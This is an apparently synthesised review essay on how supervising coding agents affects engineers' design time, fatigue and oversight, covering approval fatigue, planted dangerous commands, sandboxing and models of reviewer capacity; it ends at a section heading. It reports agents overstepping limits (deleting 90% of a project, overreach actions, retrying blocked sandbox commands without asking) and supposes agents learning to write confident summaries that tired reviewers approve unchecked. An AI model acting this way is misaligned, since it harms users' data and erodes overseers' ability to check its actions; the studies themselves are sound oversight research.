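Heavy users run more agents than most people in Jellyfish Research's data. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users for *ParallelPilot*, and the most common number of parallel sessions was three. One user who ran five or six described being almost always busy answering the agents' questions.

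## Do people who supervise agents have less time and energy for design?

An engineer with 28 minutes an hour left for her data model also needs the energy to work on it. Surveys from 2026 suggest that supervising AI closely is tiring, although they rely on self-reports. The evidence on time is harder to interpret. Agents probably save time by now, but much of that time seems to go into additional work, and some of it is offset by the time colleagues spend reviewing the code. None of the studies below measured how much of the saved time people spend on design.

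### Brain fry

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), published in *Harvard Business Review*, presents the results of a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies about their use of AI. It uses "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Among respondents who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

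The 14% doesn't show how much working time brain fry affects, because someone who had one foggy afternoon and someone who gets a headache every day would both answer yes. Respondents also had to identify the cause of their own tiredness, which is difficult after a day that also included several meetings.

Two of the workers' descriptions are more informative about design. In Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why*, a senior engineering manager used several tools to weigh technical decisions, write drafts and summarise information, but ended up putting effort into managing the tools instead of solving the problem. A finance director could no longer judge whether AI-assisted drafts made sense, and stopped work until the next day. An engineer in that state could probably still answer an agent's question about file names, but I doubt she could reliably check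 a refund rule against the rest of her data model.

The survey measured oversight by how much a person's AI tools needed direct monitoring. The CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, reports that uses of AI with high oversight took up to 14% more mental effort and were associated with 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. These differences are modest. On a five-point scale, 12% more fatigue would be a score of about 3.4 instead of 3. They also come from comparing different people, whose jobs differ in other ways. Julie Bedard told Axios that her team had seen brain fry in people regarded as high performers, who may well have harder jobs and longer days in addition to using more AI.

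Supervising agents is unlikely to be the only cause of brain fry. ITPro reports that 18% of respondents in software engineering had experienced it, compared with 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources and about 9% in management. Software developers took up agents early, so we would expect them to have the highest rate if agents were the main cause.

Workers with brain fry also reported more mistakes. Particle News, a news aggregator, says they reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones, and that 34% of them intended to leave their jobs, compared with 25% of other workers. Help Net Security describes the same links without numbers and defines major errors as those with consequences for safety, outcomes or important decisions. If tiredness causes major errors, that matters for design, where a wrong decision about invoices, for example, can affect years of records. But the workers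 counted their own errors. Those who felt overwhelmed may have remembered more of them, and those who had just made a bad one may have concluded that AI had worn them out.

Coverage of the survey departs most from the data on the number of tools. Particle News reports that people felt more productive as they went up to three AI tools and less productive beyond that. The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry* puts the drop at three or more, and infers that engineers running five or ten agents are probably producing much worse work. The survey doesn't support that inference, because it covered the number of tools and self-reported productivity, not the number of agents or the quality of work. An engineer with five Claude Code sessions is using one tool, while somebody switching between a chatbot, an image generator and a meeting summariser may not be supervising any agents. The headline of Rogelberg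 (2026), *'AI brain fry' is real*, calls workers more exhausted and "not more productive", which leaves out the gains from the first few tools.

People who used AI to reduce repetitive tasks reported less burnout, a longer-lasting exhaustion with a job, but the CHRO Association notes that they did not report less mental fatigue. Handing over the bug fixes could therefore make the engineer happier in her job without making her any less tired when she works on the data model at four in the afternoon.

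### A lighter workload with demanding supervision

The survey by Wu and colleagues comes closer to her situation, because all its respondents were using coding agents. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn posts, referrals and Prolific, a paid research panel, and received 583 submissions. They rejected 122 for reasons such as missing answers, duplicates and failed attention checks, and another 251 because the respondent finished a 20-to-30-minute survey in less than 13 minutes. Seven more failed a manual check, including one whose answer began by explaining what a strong survey response would look like. That left 203 responses.

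Such heavy screening could distort the results, but the main findings were in the same direction in both groups, and the time limit excluded none of the Prolific respondents. Developers who gave up on agents because they found supervision intolerable weren't eligible for the survey, and screening can't correct for their absence.

Of these developers, 83% reported a lighter workload and 63% reported demanding supervision. If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect about 52% to report both, and half did. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how demanding a developer finds supervising agents from the fact that they have lightened her workload.

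72% also said agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required. A task can take less effort overall even if supervising the agent is demanding, because developers rated how hard each activity was, not how long it lasted. Twenty minutes of reading unfamiliar code may be very demanding and still leave the engineer less tired than four hours of writing code. However, the activities developers most often found demanding were tracking changes across files and sessions, understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%), and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Like design, these all require keeping a lot in mind at once, so even short spells might use up energy the engineer needs for her data model.

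Designing while an agent runs means monitoring it during another task. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents during other tasks tended to agree more that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work. The correlation was moderate at best, at 0.337 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and accounted for about 11% of the variation in people's rankings.

The link also isn't specific to monitoring. Wu and colleagues tested 198 such pairs of answers and found significant links in 90, so some people may have been unhappy with their jobs and rated many things badly. Enjoyment had little to do with the demands of supervision. About a quarter of respondents agreed that agents had both made coding more enjoyable and reduced their satisfaction. One of them said that moving from writing code to reviewing it "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week".

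### Do agents save time?

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known evidence that AI slows developers down, but it is now mostly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had made them faster.

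In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have slowed them slightly. METR believes the true saving is larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helps most. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

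Another of METR's measurement problems matters more for design. Some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. If the engineer hands over the refund fix, works on her data model for 12 minutes and then reviews the fix for three, the fix took either three minutes or 15, depending on whether she counts the 12 minutes. Neither figure includes the two minutes she then needs to get back into the data model. A trial that times only the delegated task will miss those two minutes even if every participant keeps perfect records, so agents could speed up every task in the trial while slowing down the design work done alongside it.

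### Where the saved time goes

Much of the time that AI saves seems to go into work that people would otherwise not have done. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a gap like this. AI makes it quick to build something like an interactive dashboard, which would have taken a long time by hand but may not matter much to the project.

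These numbers should be read with a lot of caution because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in 2025, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. But Anthropic's (2025) survey of 132 engineers and researchers found a gap in the same direction. For most kinds of task, respondents reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, and this work again included dashboards.

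Anthropic couldn't tell from its data what people did with the time they saved. They might have spent it on more engineering, reviewing Claude's output or activities outside work, and some of it may since have gone into the extra time they spend in meetings. Although employees saved time on average, some spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude, usually because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did.

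From April to December 2025, Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, and Aruna Ranganathan studied a US technology company with about 200 employees. The departments they covered included engineering, product, design, research and operations (Fortune, 2026). Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that she was regularly on site, observing how people structured their days and moved between tasks, and that she conducted more than 40 interviews. Her observations, unlike surveys, did not rely on people to reconstruct how their work had changed.

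Ye and Ranganathan concluded that AI intensified work instead of reducing it. Employees took on work that someone else would previously have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept several tasks going at once, with agents running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes a passage from their article in which some employees wrote code by hand while AI generated an alternative version, and others revived tasks they had long put off. Willison recognised this from his own work and called the productivity boost "exhausting".

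Losing these pauses may harm design in a way that wouldn't show up in a count of working hours. Lunch is the kind of undemanding break that helped people in the incubation experiments. An engineer who prompts an agent on her way to lunch may spend the break wondering how it is doing, and she will return to a finished change that needs review before she has looked at her data model.

While prompting and experimenting, employees talked about momentum and new abilities. When they looked back over a longer period, some described feeling busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. The same person could therefore give a survey a cheerful answer if it asks about the last session, or a weary one if it asks about the last month.

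Ye and Ranganathan studied one company without a comparison group, so they can't rule out that the workload would have grown anyway. The extra work also isn't necessarily worse than design. An engineer who uses her saved time for an overdue redesign of the billing system has used it well. But the researchers' observations give reason to doubt that an hour saved by an agent becomes an hour for design, because AI made other available work easy to start and people started it, often without being asked.

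### Review work at one company

Agents can also take time from people who don't supervise them, because somebody has to review the code the agents write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before it is merged into the product.

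The company roughly reached the target after ten months. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, about 1.5 times, to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after adoption and allowed for changes that affected everyone. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
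| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Days per month on which a developer was active | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Share of activity outside normal hours | 7% | 11% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewing didn't necessarily take twice as much time, though, because the share of pull requests on which a human commented fell by almost half. By my arithmetic, each reviewer commented on only about a tenth more pull requests than before. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while approvals without a comment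 roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have limited the extra time they spent largely by looking less closely, and the company had AI do much of the remaining review.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects, though a maintainer may read a change without leaving a record.

Reviewing less may protect time for design in the short run, but review is also how developers learn what their colleagues have changed. If the engineer approves a change to how the system stores tax rates without reviewing it carefully, she has more of the morning for design, but she may then design a data model that assumes the rates are still stored the old way.

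When people at the company did review AI-written changes, the time from first human review to merge was about 20% longer than for other changes by the same developer in the same month, after allowing for size. The AI-written changes also received about 9% more comments from people, but went through no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis, of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. AI-written code took more reviewing in both analyses, but only the larger one found extra rounds. Extra rounds would be worse than longer discussions for someone doing design work between reviews, because each round means returning to the same change.

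The increase in evening and weekend activity fits what Ye saw at the other company. Some of it may be an artefact, because each additional pull request leaves another timestamp. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the rise in output, according to calculations by He and colleagues.

Managers' output rose the most, by about 86% when they adopted AI. He and colleagues think AI let managers who had written little code contribute more. This fits Graham's two schedules, since an agent can work through the long stretches a manager's day lacks. That is a real benefit of delegation, but it shows that people can get code written in a fragmented day, and writing code is easier to delegate than working out what it should do. Pull requests don't measure the work of deciding what to build, and He and colleagues list design among the work their data leave out.

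### Who makes the design decisions?

The best evidence that people keep the design work when they delegate comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as the user's or Claude's. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

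In the billing system, the engineer would decide that old invoices must keep their original prices, and the agent would find the files to change. But many decisions about a data model fall partly into both categories. For example, choosing whether to store the agreed price on each invoice line or keep a dated record of catalogue prices settles both the approach and what code to write. If she leaves that choice to the agent, she has delegated a design decision that the classifier might record as execution.

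Anthropic's study also suggests that people who keep control of the design have to attend to the agent more often. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. Easy tasks might explain part of this difference, because they need less direction and fewer messages. Users' expertise probably matters too, since Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for experts and five for novices. An engineer who knows exactly what she wants from a refund fix can explain it once and return to her own work.

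People's accounts of what they delegate are consistent with the 70% figure. In the Anthropic interviews, staff consistently said they kept for themselves high-level thinking and design decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the organisation. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53% of developers gave agents high autonomy in testing, but only 34% did so in planning. When they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, 51% worked without an agent. What people delegate is changing, however. Code design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use among Anthropic's staff between February and August 2025.

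People who keep the design decisions don't necessarily have more time for them, and there is little evidence that they do. Help Net Security reports that handing off repetitive duties created more room for creative work, and some of Anthropic's engineers said they could now think more about the product and its users than about the code. Another engineer estimated that at least 70% of their work had shifted from writing new code to reviewing and revising it. Anthropic staff also reported smaller productivity gains in design and planning than in any other kind of task.

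Studies of older coding assistants offer limited guidance on this question. He and colleagues cite observational studies in which developers with such tools shifted their effort towards core coding but also had more coordination to do. Core coding isn't necessarily design, and an assistant that suggests the next few lines doesn't free developers to do something else. Checking the suggestions also takes time, and Wu and colleagues cite a study in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying those from GitHub Copilot.

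### Making a decision and thinking it through

An engineer can make a design decision in a second. If the agent offers her three ways to represent a partial refund and she picks one, a classifier could count that as a planning decision whether she spent the morning working out how refunds, taxes and plan changes affect one another or just picked the option that sounded best. Claude Code stopped on its own most often to offer a choice of approaches, so a fair number of the planning decisions that people made may have been choices from a list.

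Choosing from a list is often adequate. The list can include an option she hadn't thought of, and if she chooses badly, she can change the layout of a refund email next week. The data model is harder to change, because once the system has issued thousands of invoices, storing prices differently means converting all of them. She needs to find the conflict between partial refunds and tax rates before then, and it may not appear in any of the three options.

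Counting decisions also doesn't show how much thought each one gets. An engineer who used to run one piece of work a day and make all its planning decisions might now run four and make 70% of them. By Anthropic's measure she would still be in charge of the design, but she would be making almost three times as many planning decisions as before, with perhaps a third of the time for each.

None of the studies in this section measured how long people's unbroken stretches of design last or how good the resulting designs are, so they can't show whether someone who supervises agents still thinks her design decisions through. METR asked its 349 respondents how they divided their working time between activities, but it has not analysed the answers. Even if it did, the totals would not distinguish one three-hour block from twelve 15-minute ones.

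The available measures of quality are indirect. At the company that doubled its output, the share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, and neither did the rate of bug fixes following AI-written changes. Both measures detect code that fails soon after release, but they can miss design problems such as a poor data model, which can work for a year and then make every new feature harder to build. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues points both ways. Their own study found that an AI coding tool increased the complexity of open-source projects, while an experiment found that other developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI help. Even where complexity does rise, the cause may be the agent's coding style rather than a lack of time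 to think.

One of Anthropic's engineers described a loss that would be hard to detect with any of these measures. Someone who debugs a difficult problem by hand reads a lot of irrelevant documentation and code, and learns how the system works along the way. A colleague disagreed, saying that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning in some areas. If the first engineer is right, our engineer was also learning how refunds behave during the four hours a day she spent on billing bugs, and she will have to learn that some other way before she can design around it.

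## Do frequent approval requests make oversight better?

An approval request is worth the interruption if it lets the engineer stop the bug-fixing agent from deleting the only copy of a customer's invoices, even if she loses her place in a refund rule. But suppose she answers 30 requests a day without reading them. If each takes 20 seconds to answer and she needs another minute to get back into the data model, she loses 40 minutes of design time a day and gains no protection. She would do better to switch the requests off, because she would then at least know that nobody was checking the agent's actions.

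The value of an approval request depends on how people answer it, and results vary widely. In one experiment, people refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. In another, people refused about 14% of plainly dangerous commands.

### Habituation and approval fatigue

People respond less to a signal the more often it recurs without consequences. Psychologists call this habituation, and security researchers have found it with repeated computer warnings. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare coding agents' approval requests to these warnings.

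Most approval requests are harmless, and many look alike. Approving one gets the agent moving again, while refusing it may mean writing an explanation. So people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue."

The term covers two processes that may need different remedies. One is tiredness, and a tired engineer should review better after a break. The other is a learned expectation that requests are harmless. An engineer who has learned this from 200 harmless requests may still be approving them without checking the next morning, even when well rested. Few of the studies below can separate the two processes.

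### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later gave a figure of 97%. In that announcement, Anthropic was also making a case for auto mode, which replaced manual approval as the default for new sessions on several subscription plans.

An approval rate alone can't show whether people read the requests. Suppose the engineer gets 100 requests, two of them dangerous. If she reads carefully, refuses both and also refuses a harmless one she misunderstood, her approval rate is 97%. If she approves both dangerous requests and refuses three harmless ones at random, it is also 97%. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but considers the rate high enough to suggest that many users approve by reflex.

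The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to disagree with it. The comparison isn't quite fair, since people may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they have spotted a danger. But plans also give people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while the most informative displays accompany file edits and whole plans.

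### One dangerous command among many

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

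Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue with a coding agent, but it isn't conclusive. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to plant the command.

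Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and that figure rose by only about 12 percentage points later. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands, or saw no reason to care about a test environment that held none of their own work. An engineer working on a real billing system would have more at stake, so she might catch considerably more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

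### How practitioners answer requests

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect this is an underestimate because the answers were self-reported.

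Much of this looks like sorting requests by how much attention they need, rather than indifference. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they checked requests more closely when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. An engineer who quickly approves the hundredth request to run her tests, but stops at a request to delete a table, is using her attention sensibly. She can only do this if the prompt lets her tell at a glance which requests need a closer look. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

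Wanting to work quickly can discourage careful review. One interviewee said that careful review defeated the purpose of using an agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that with a deadline three hours away, he wouldn't read anything and would just test the result before shipping it.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Some researchers have proposed systems that learn from a person's past decisions which requests to grant automatically. If the engineer approves 40 database scripts just to get back to her refund rules, such a system might wrongly infer that she trusts database scripts.

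### Reports of agents mishandling files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The reports were posted between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly on GitHub, and covered 13 products. In 158 of them, somebody had suffered confirmed harm, such as lost documents. The rest described attacks demonstrated by researchers or weaknesses not yet shown to have caused harm.

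User review was a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. The researchers attribute this to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise have had to answer in a session. One person turned off deletion protection so an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises everything inside the script. In another example, a user asked an agent to replace one word in a file, and the approval prompt showed a long chain of commands. Even a well-rested engineer who saw few prompts could read either of these carefully and still not know what she was agreeing to.

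These counts can't show how often approval requests prevent harm. Someone who refuses a bad request has nothing to report, so the counts leave out the successes. The 80 reports also don't establish that approval requests would have saved the files, since many of those users might have approved the damaging action anyway.

The reports are more useful for deciding which requests should interrupt the user. Among cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved permanent loss and 31% were easy to repair. If the engineer's agent edits a file that she can restore in seconds, she loses little by waiting until the next breakpoint to check it. But she can't recover data that has no backup by reviewing the deletion afterwards.

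### Three ways of giving permission

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared approval requests with two alternatives. In the experiment, 113 US residents from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of email, travel and errands, with 18 actions. The task required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the task called for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

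One group approved or refused every action as it came up. For a second group, a language model had screened the actions in advance. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

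| Result | Approval of every action | Automatic screening | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1). But this comparison wasn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the rules group. Among randomly assigned participants, the gap was 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2). That comparison is cleaner but includes only 16 people who wrote rules. In the full sample, the rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic screening, but this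 difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

These results suggest that approval requests are of some use. People who had to approve or refuse each action refused about 60% of the overreaching actions but only about 6% of the required ones. If they had been clicking by reflex, they would have refused both at the same rate.

These results are weaker evidence against rules, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent the decision back to a prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked 31 cases of overreach without interrupting anyone, though they also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

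It is unclear why people who had written rules approved requests so much more often. Part of the difference may be that some of the strictest had chosen "never" and so saw fewer requests, which would leave more lenient people answering, but this can't explain all of it. For a $12 travel insurance policy, 31 of the 35 people in the rules group saw a request and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had all refused, 54% would have approved, compared with 35% of the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this.

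The rules group also provides some evidence that people's approvals don't always match their preferences. In 56 cases, the system asked participants about an overreach action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those they approved it.

Overreach isn't always a mistake. Among participants who had to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, and many probably welcomed the offer. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control despite differences in what they blocked, so an engineer's confidence in her own supervision is weak evidence of how well it works.

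### Can a short experiment show fatigue?

The study's eighteen requests are too few to show how people decide after 200. Participants who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each decision and finished in under two and a half minutes. According to Anthropic, developers may face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day, often in the middle of a project.

The results don't fit a simple account of fatigue, because the people who answered the most requests approved the smallest share of overreach. Automatic screening cut the requests from 18 to 10 but didn't improve the answers to the remaining ones. However, the results provide little evidence about a working week, and Yan notes that repeated decisions could still produce fatigue in longer use.

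The experiment also made the requests unusually easy to judge. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants saw it often, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Anthropic's test included only one dangerous command, hidden among otherwise genuine prompts. These differences, along with different participants and different definitions of a mistake, may explain much of the gap between 60% and 14%.

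Neither experiment interrupted people during demanding work of their own. The engineer would be judging a script while still thinking about partial refunds, and Leroy's findings on attention residue suggest she would judge it less well. To measure fatigue properly, researchers would have to follow the same people through hundreds of requests and plant bad ones at random points.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

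Without such data, Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets worse with use. In the model, software gives each agent action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person. The chance that this person catches a dangerous action depends on how many requests she has already answered:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

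Here r is her reliability, n is the number of requests so far, and C is her capacity, the number she can review before she begins to tire. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. By the 45th request she catches 60%, and from the 65th onwards she catches 20%.

If the threshold for requesting approval is high, the software runs too many dangerous actions without showing them to anyone. If it is low, harmless requests wear the reviewer out before the dangerous ones reach her. Turan ran the model on 125 actions to find what share should be sent for approval to let the fewest dangerous ones through.

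| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send to the person | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

So in the model, requesting approval for every action is less safe than requesting it for roughly two thirds of them. This result comes from a simulation. Turan chose the rate of decline and the 20% floor instead of fitting them to anyone's behaviour, and says the result follows from assuming that the reviewer tires. The formula also has no term for rest, so the reviewer never recovers, and every request tires her equally, whether it is a familiar test command or an unreadable script.

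The best share of actions to send to a person wouldn't apply to the engineer's day either. Turan deliberately filled the set with hard cases and classified 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous enough to need a person's approval or a block, so even the best setting sends the person most of the actions. In ordinary coding work, where dangerous actions are presumably much rarer, the best share could be far lower.

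The result also depends on how well the software identifies dangerous actions. Suppose the engineer's agents take 100 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly, and her capacity is 25. If she reviews all 100, she catches between five and six of the dangerous ones, according to Turan's formula. If the software sends her only 30, including all ten dangerous ones, she catches nearly all ten and has 70 fewer interruptions. But if those 30 include only five of the dangerous actions, she can catch at most five, which is slightly worse than if she had reviewed all 100.

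The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous request matters at least as much. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% at the start. If the engineer starts that low, she will approve most of the dangerous requests that reach her, however few requests she sees, and clearer prompts might help more than fewer prompts.

### Does supervising agents erode the ability to supervise?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem goes beyond approval fatigue, because extended use of AI wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They think today's agents make this worse by requiring a person to pursue her own goal, follow a fast stream of actions and authorise risky ones, all at once. As she does less of the thinking herself, she becomes less able to step in when something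 serious goes wrong, as Bainbridge warned in 1983.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when training agents, tired reviewers could teach agents to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without close checking. This worry is reasonable but still hypothetical, with no measured case to support it.

The evidence supports part of this position, that people scrutinise requests less as they accumulate. People report this themselves, and Anthropic's test probably shows it too. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user is expected to authorise. People have adapted, but often by reviewing less. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude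 Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

None of this shows that people lose the ability to supervise. A tester who approves a dangerous command may be able to recognize the danger but not have read the command. To show a loss of ability, researchers would have to test the same people before and after months of supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of skill loss under automation and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Their claim about agents relies heavily on applying such results to supervision, but writing an essay is quite different from judging an agent's command.

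Their slogan also combines two causes that call for different remedies. The engineer may forget how refunds work because she delegates billing bugs to the agent, and she would forget just as much if it never asked her anything. She may also stop reading requests because there are too many. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both, including regular practice without AI for the first and enforced breaks for the second.

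Yan's experiment gives some reason to be less pessimistic. People with no software background refused most of the overreach when they had to approve or refuse every action in a short session with clear descriptions. The longer-term decline that Mitchell and colleagues fear may still occur, but today's prompts could be as much to blame for poor answers as the people answering them.

Some of their other remedies would require more effort from the engineer at each interruption. For example, an agent could ask her at high-stakes moments what assumption her approval rests on. Her answer might be worth several minutes before an agent alters the live billing database. If she had to answer every time an agent ran the tests, the question would take up her morning and she would soon have a stock reply.

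## Which tools reduce the interruptions?

A tool that stops sending the engineer harmless approval requests removes little protection if she already approves most requests without reading them. Tools can also decide whether an agent's question is worth asking, choose when to deliver it, or make it quicker to check on a run. The makers of coding agents have published figures on how much they can reduce approval requests. The theory of when to interrupt people is much older than these agents, but today's tools use little of it.

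### Confining the agent

A sandbox limits what a program can reach on a computer or network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code with two boundaries enforced by the operating system. The agent can change files only in the folder it is working in, and it can connect only to approved servers. It runs commands freely within these limits and asks the user only when it needs to go outside them. Each boundary would be weak without the other, because an agent with open network access could send the user's secret keys to a stranger, and one with access to every file could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

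The limits also apply to every program the agent starts. This helps with requests such as the one to run the setup script, where the engineer can't tell from the command what she is approving.

Anthropic says sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. With the same reduction, the engineer who lost 40 minutes a day to 30 requests would answer about five and lose under seven minutes.

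A sandbox protects only what is outside the folder. Inside the folder, the agent can still delete work that exists nowhere else, and it can misread the refund rules as easily as before. Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because the user has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

Cursor, which makes a competing agent, reports a smaller effect. Its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones (Haugland, 2026, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*). The two percentages may not measure the same thing, since Anthropic counted permission prompts and Cursor counted stops. A sandbox can't prevent an agent from stopping to ask a question, such as one about refunds, so if Cursor counted those stops, we would expect a smaller drop.

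Cursor also found that agents kept retrying a blocked command without asking for permission to leave the sandbox. An engineer would see no prompt and might assume all was well. The company changed the error messages to state which limit the agent had hit, and agents then recovered much better.

### Letting a model approve actions

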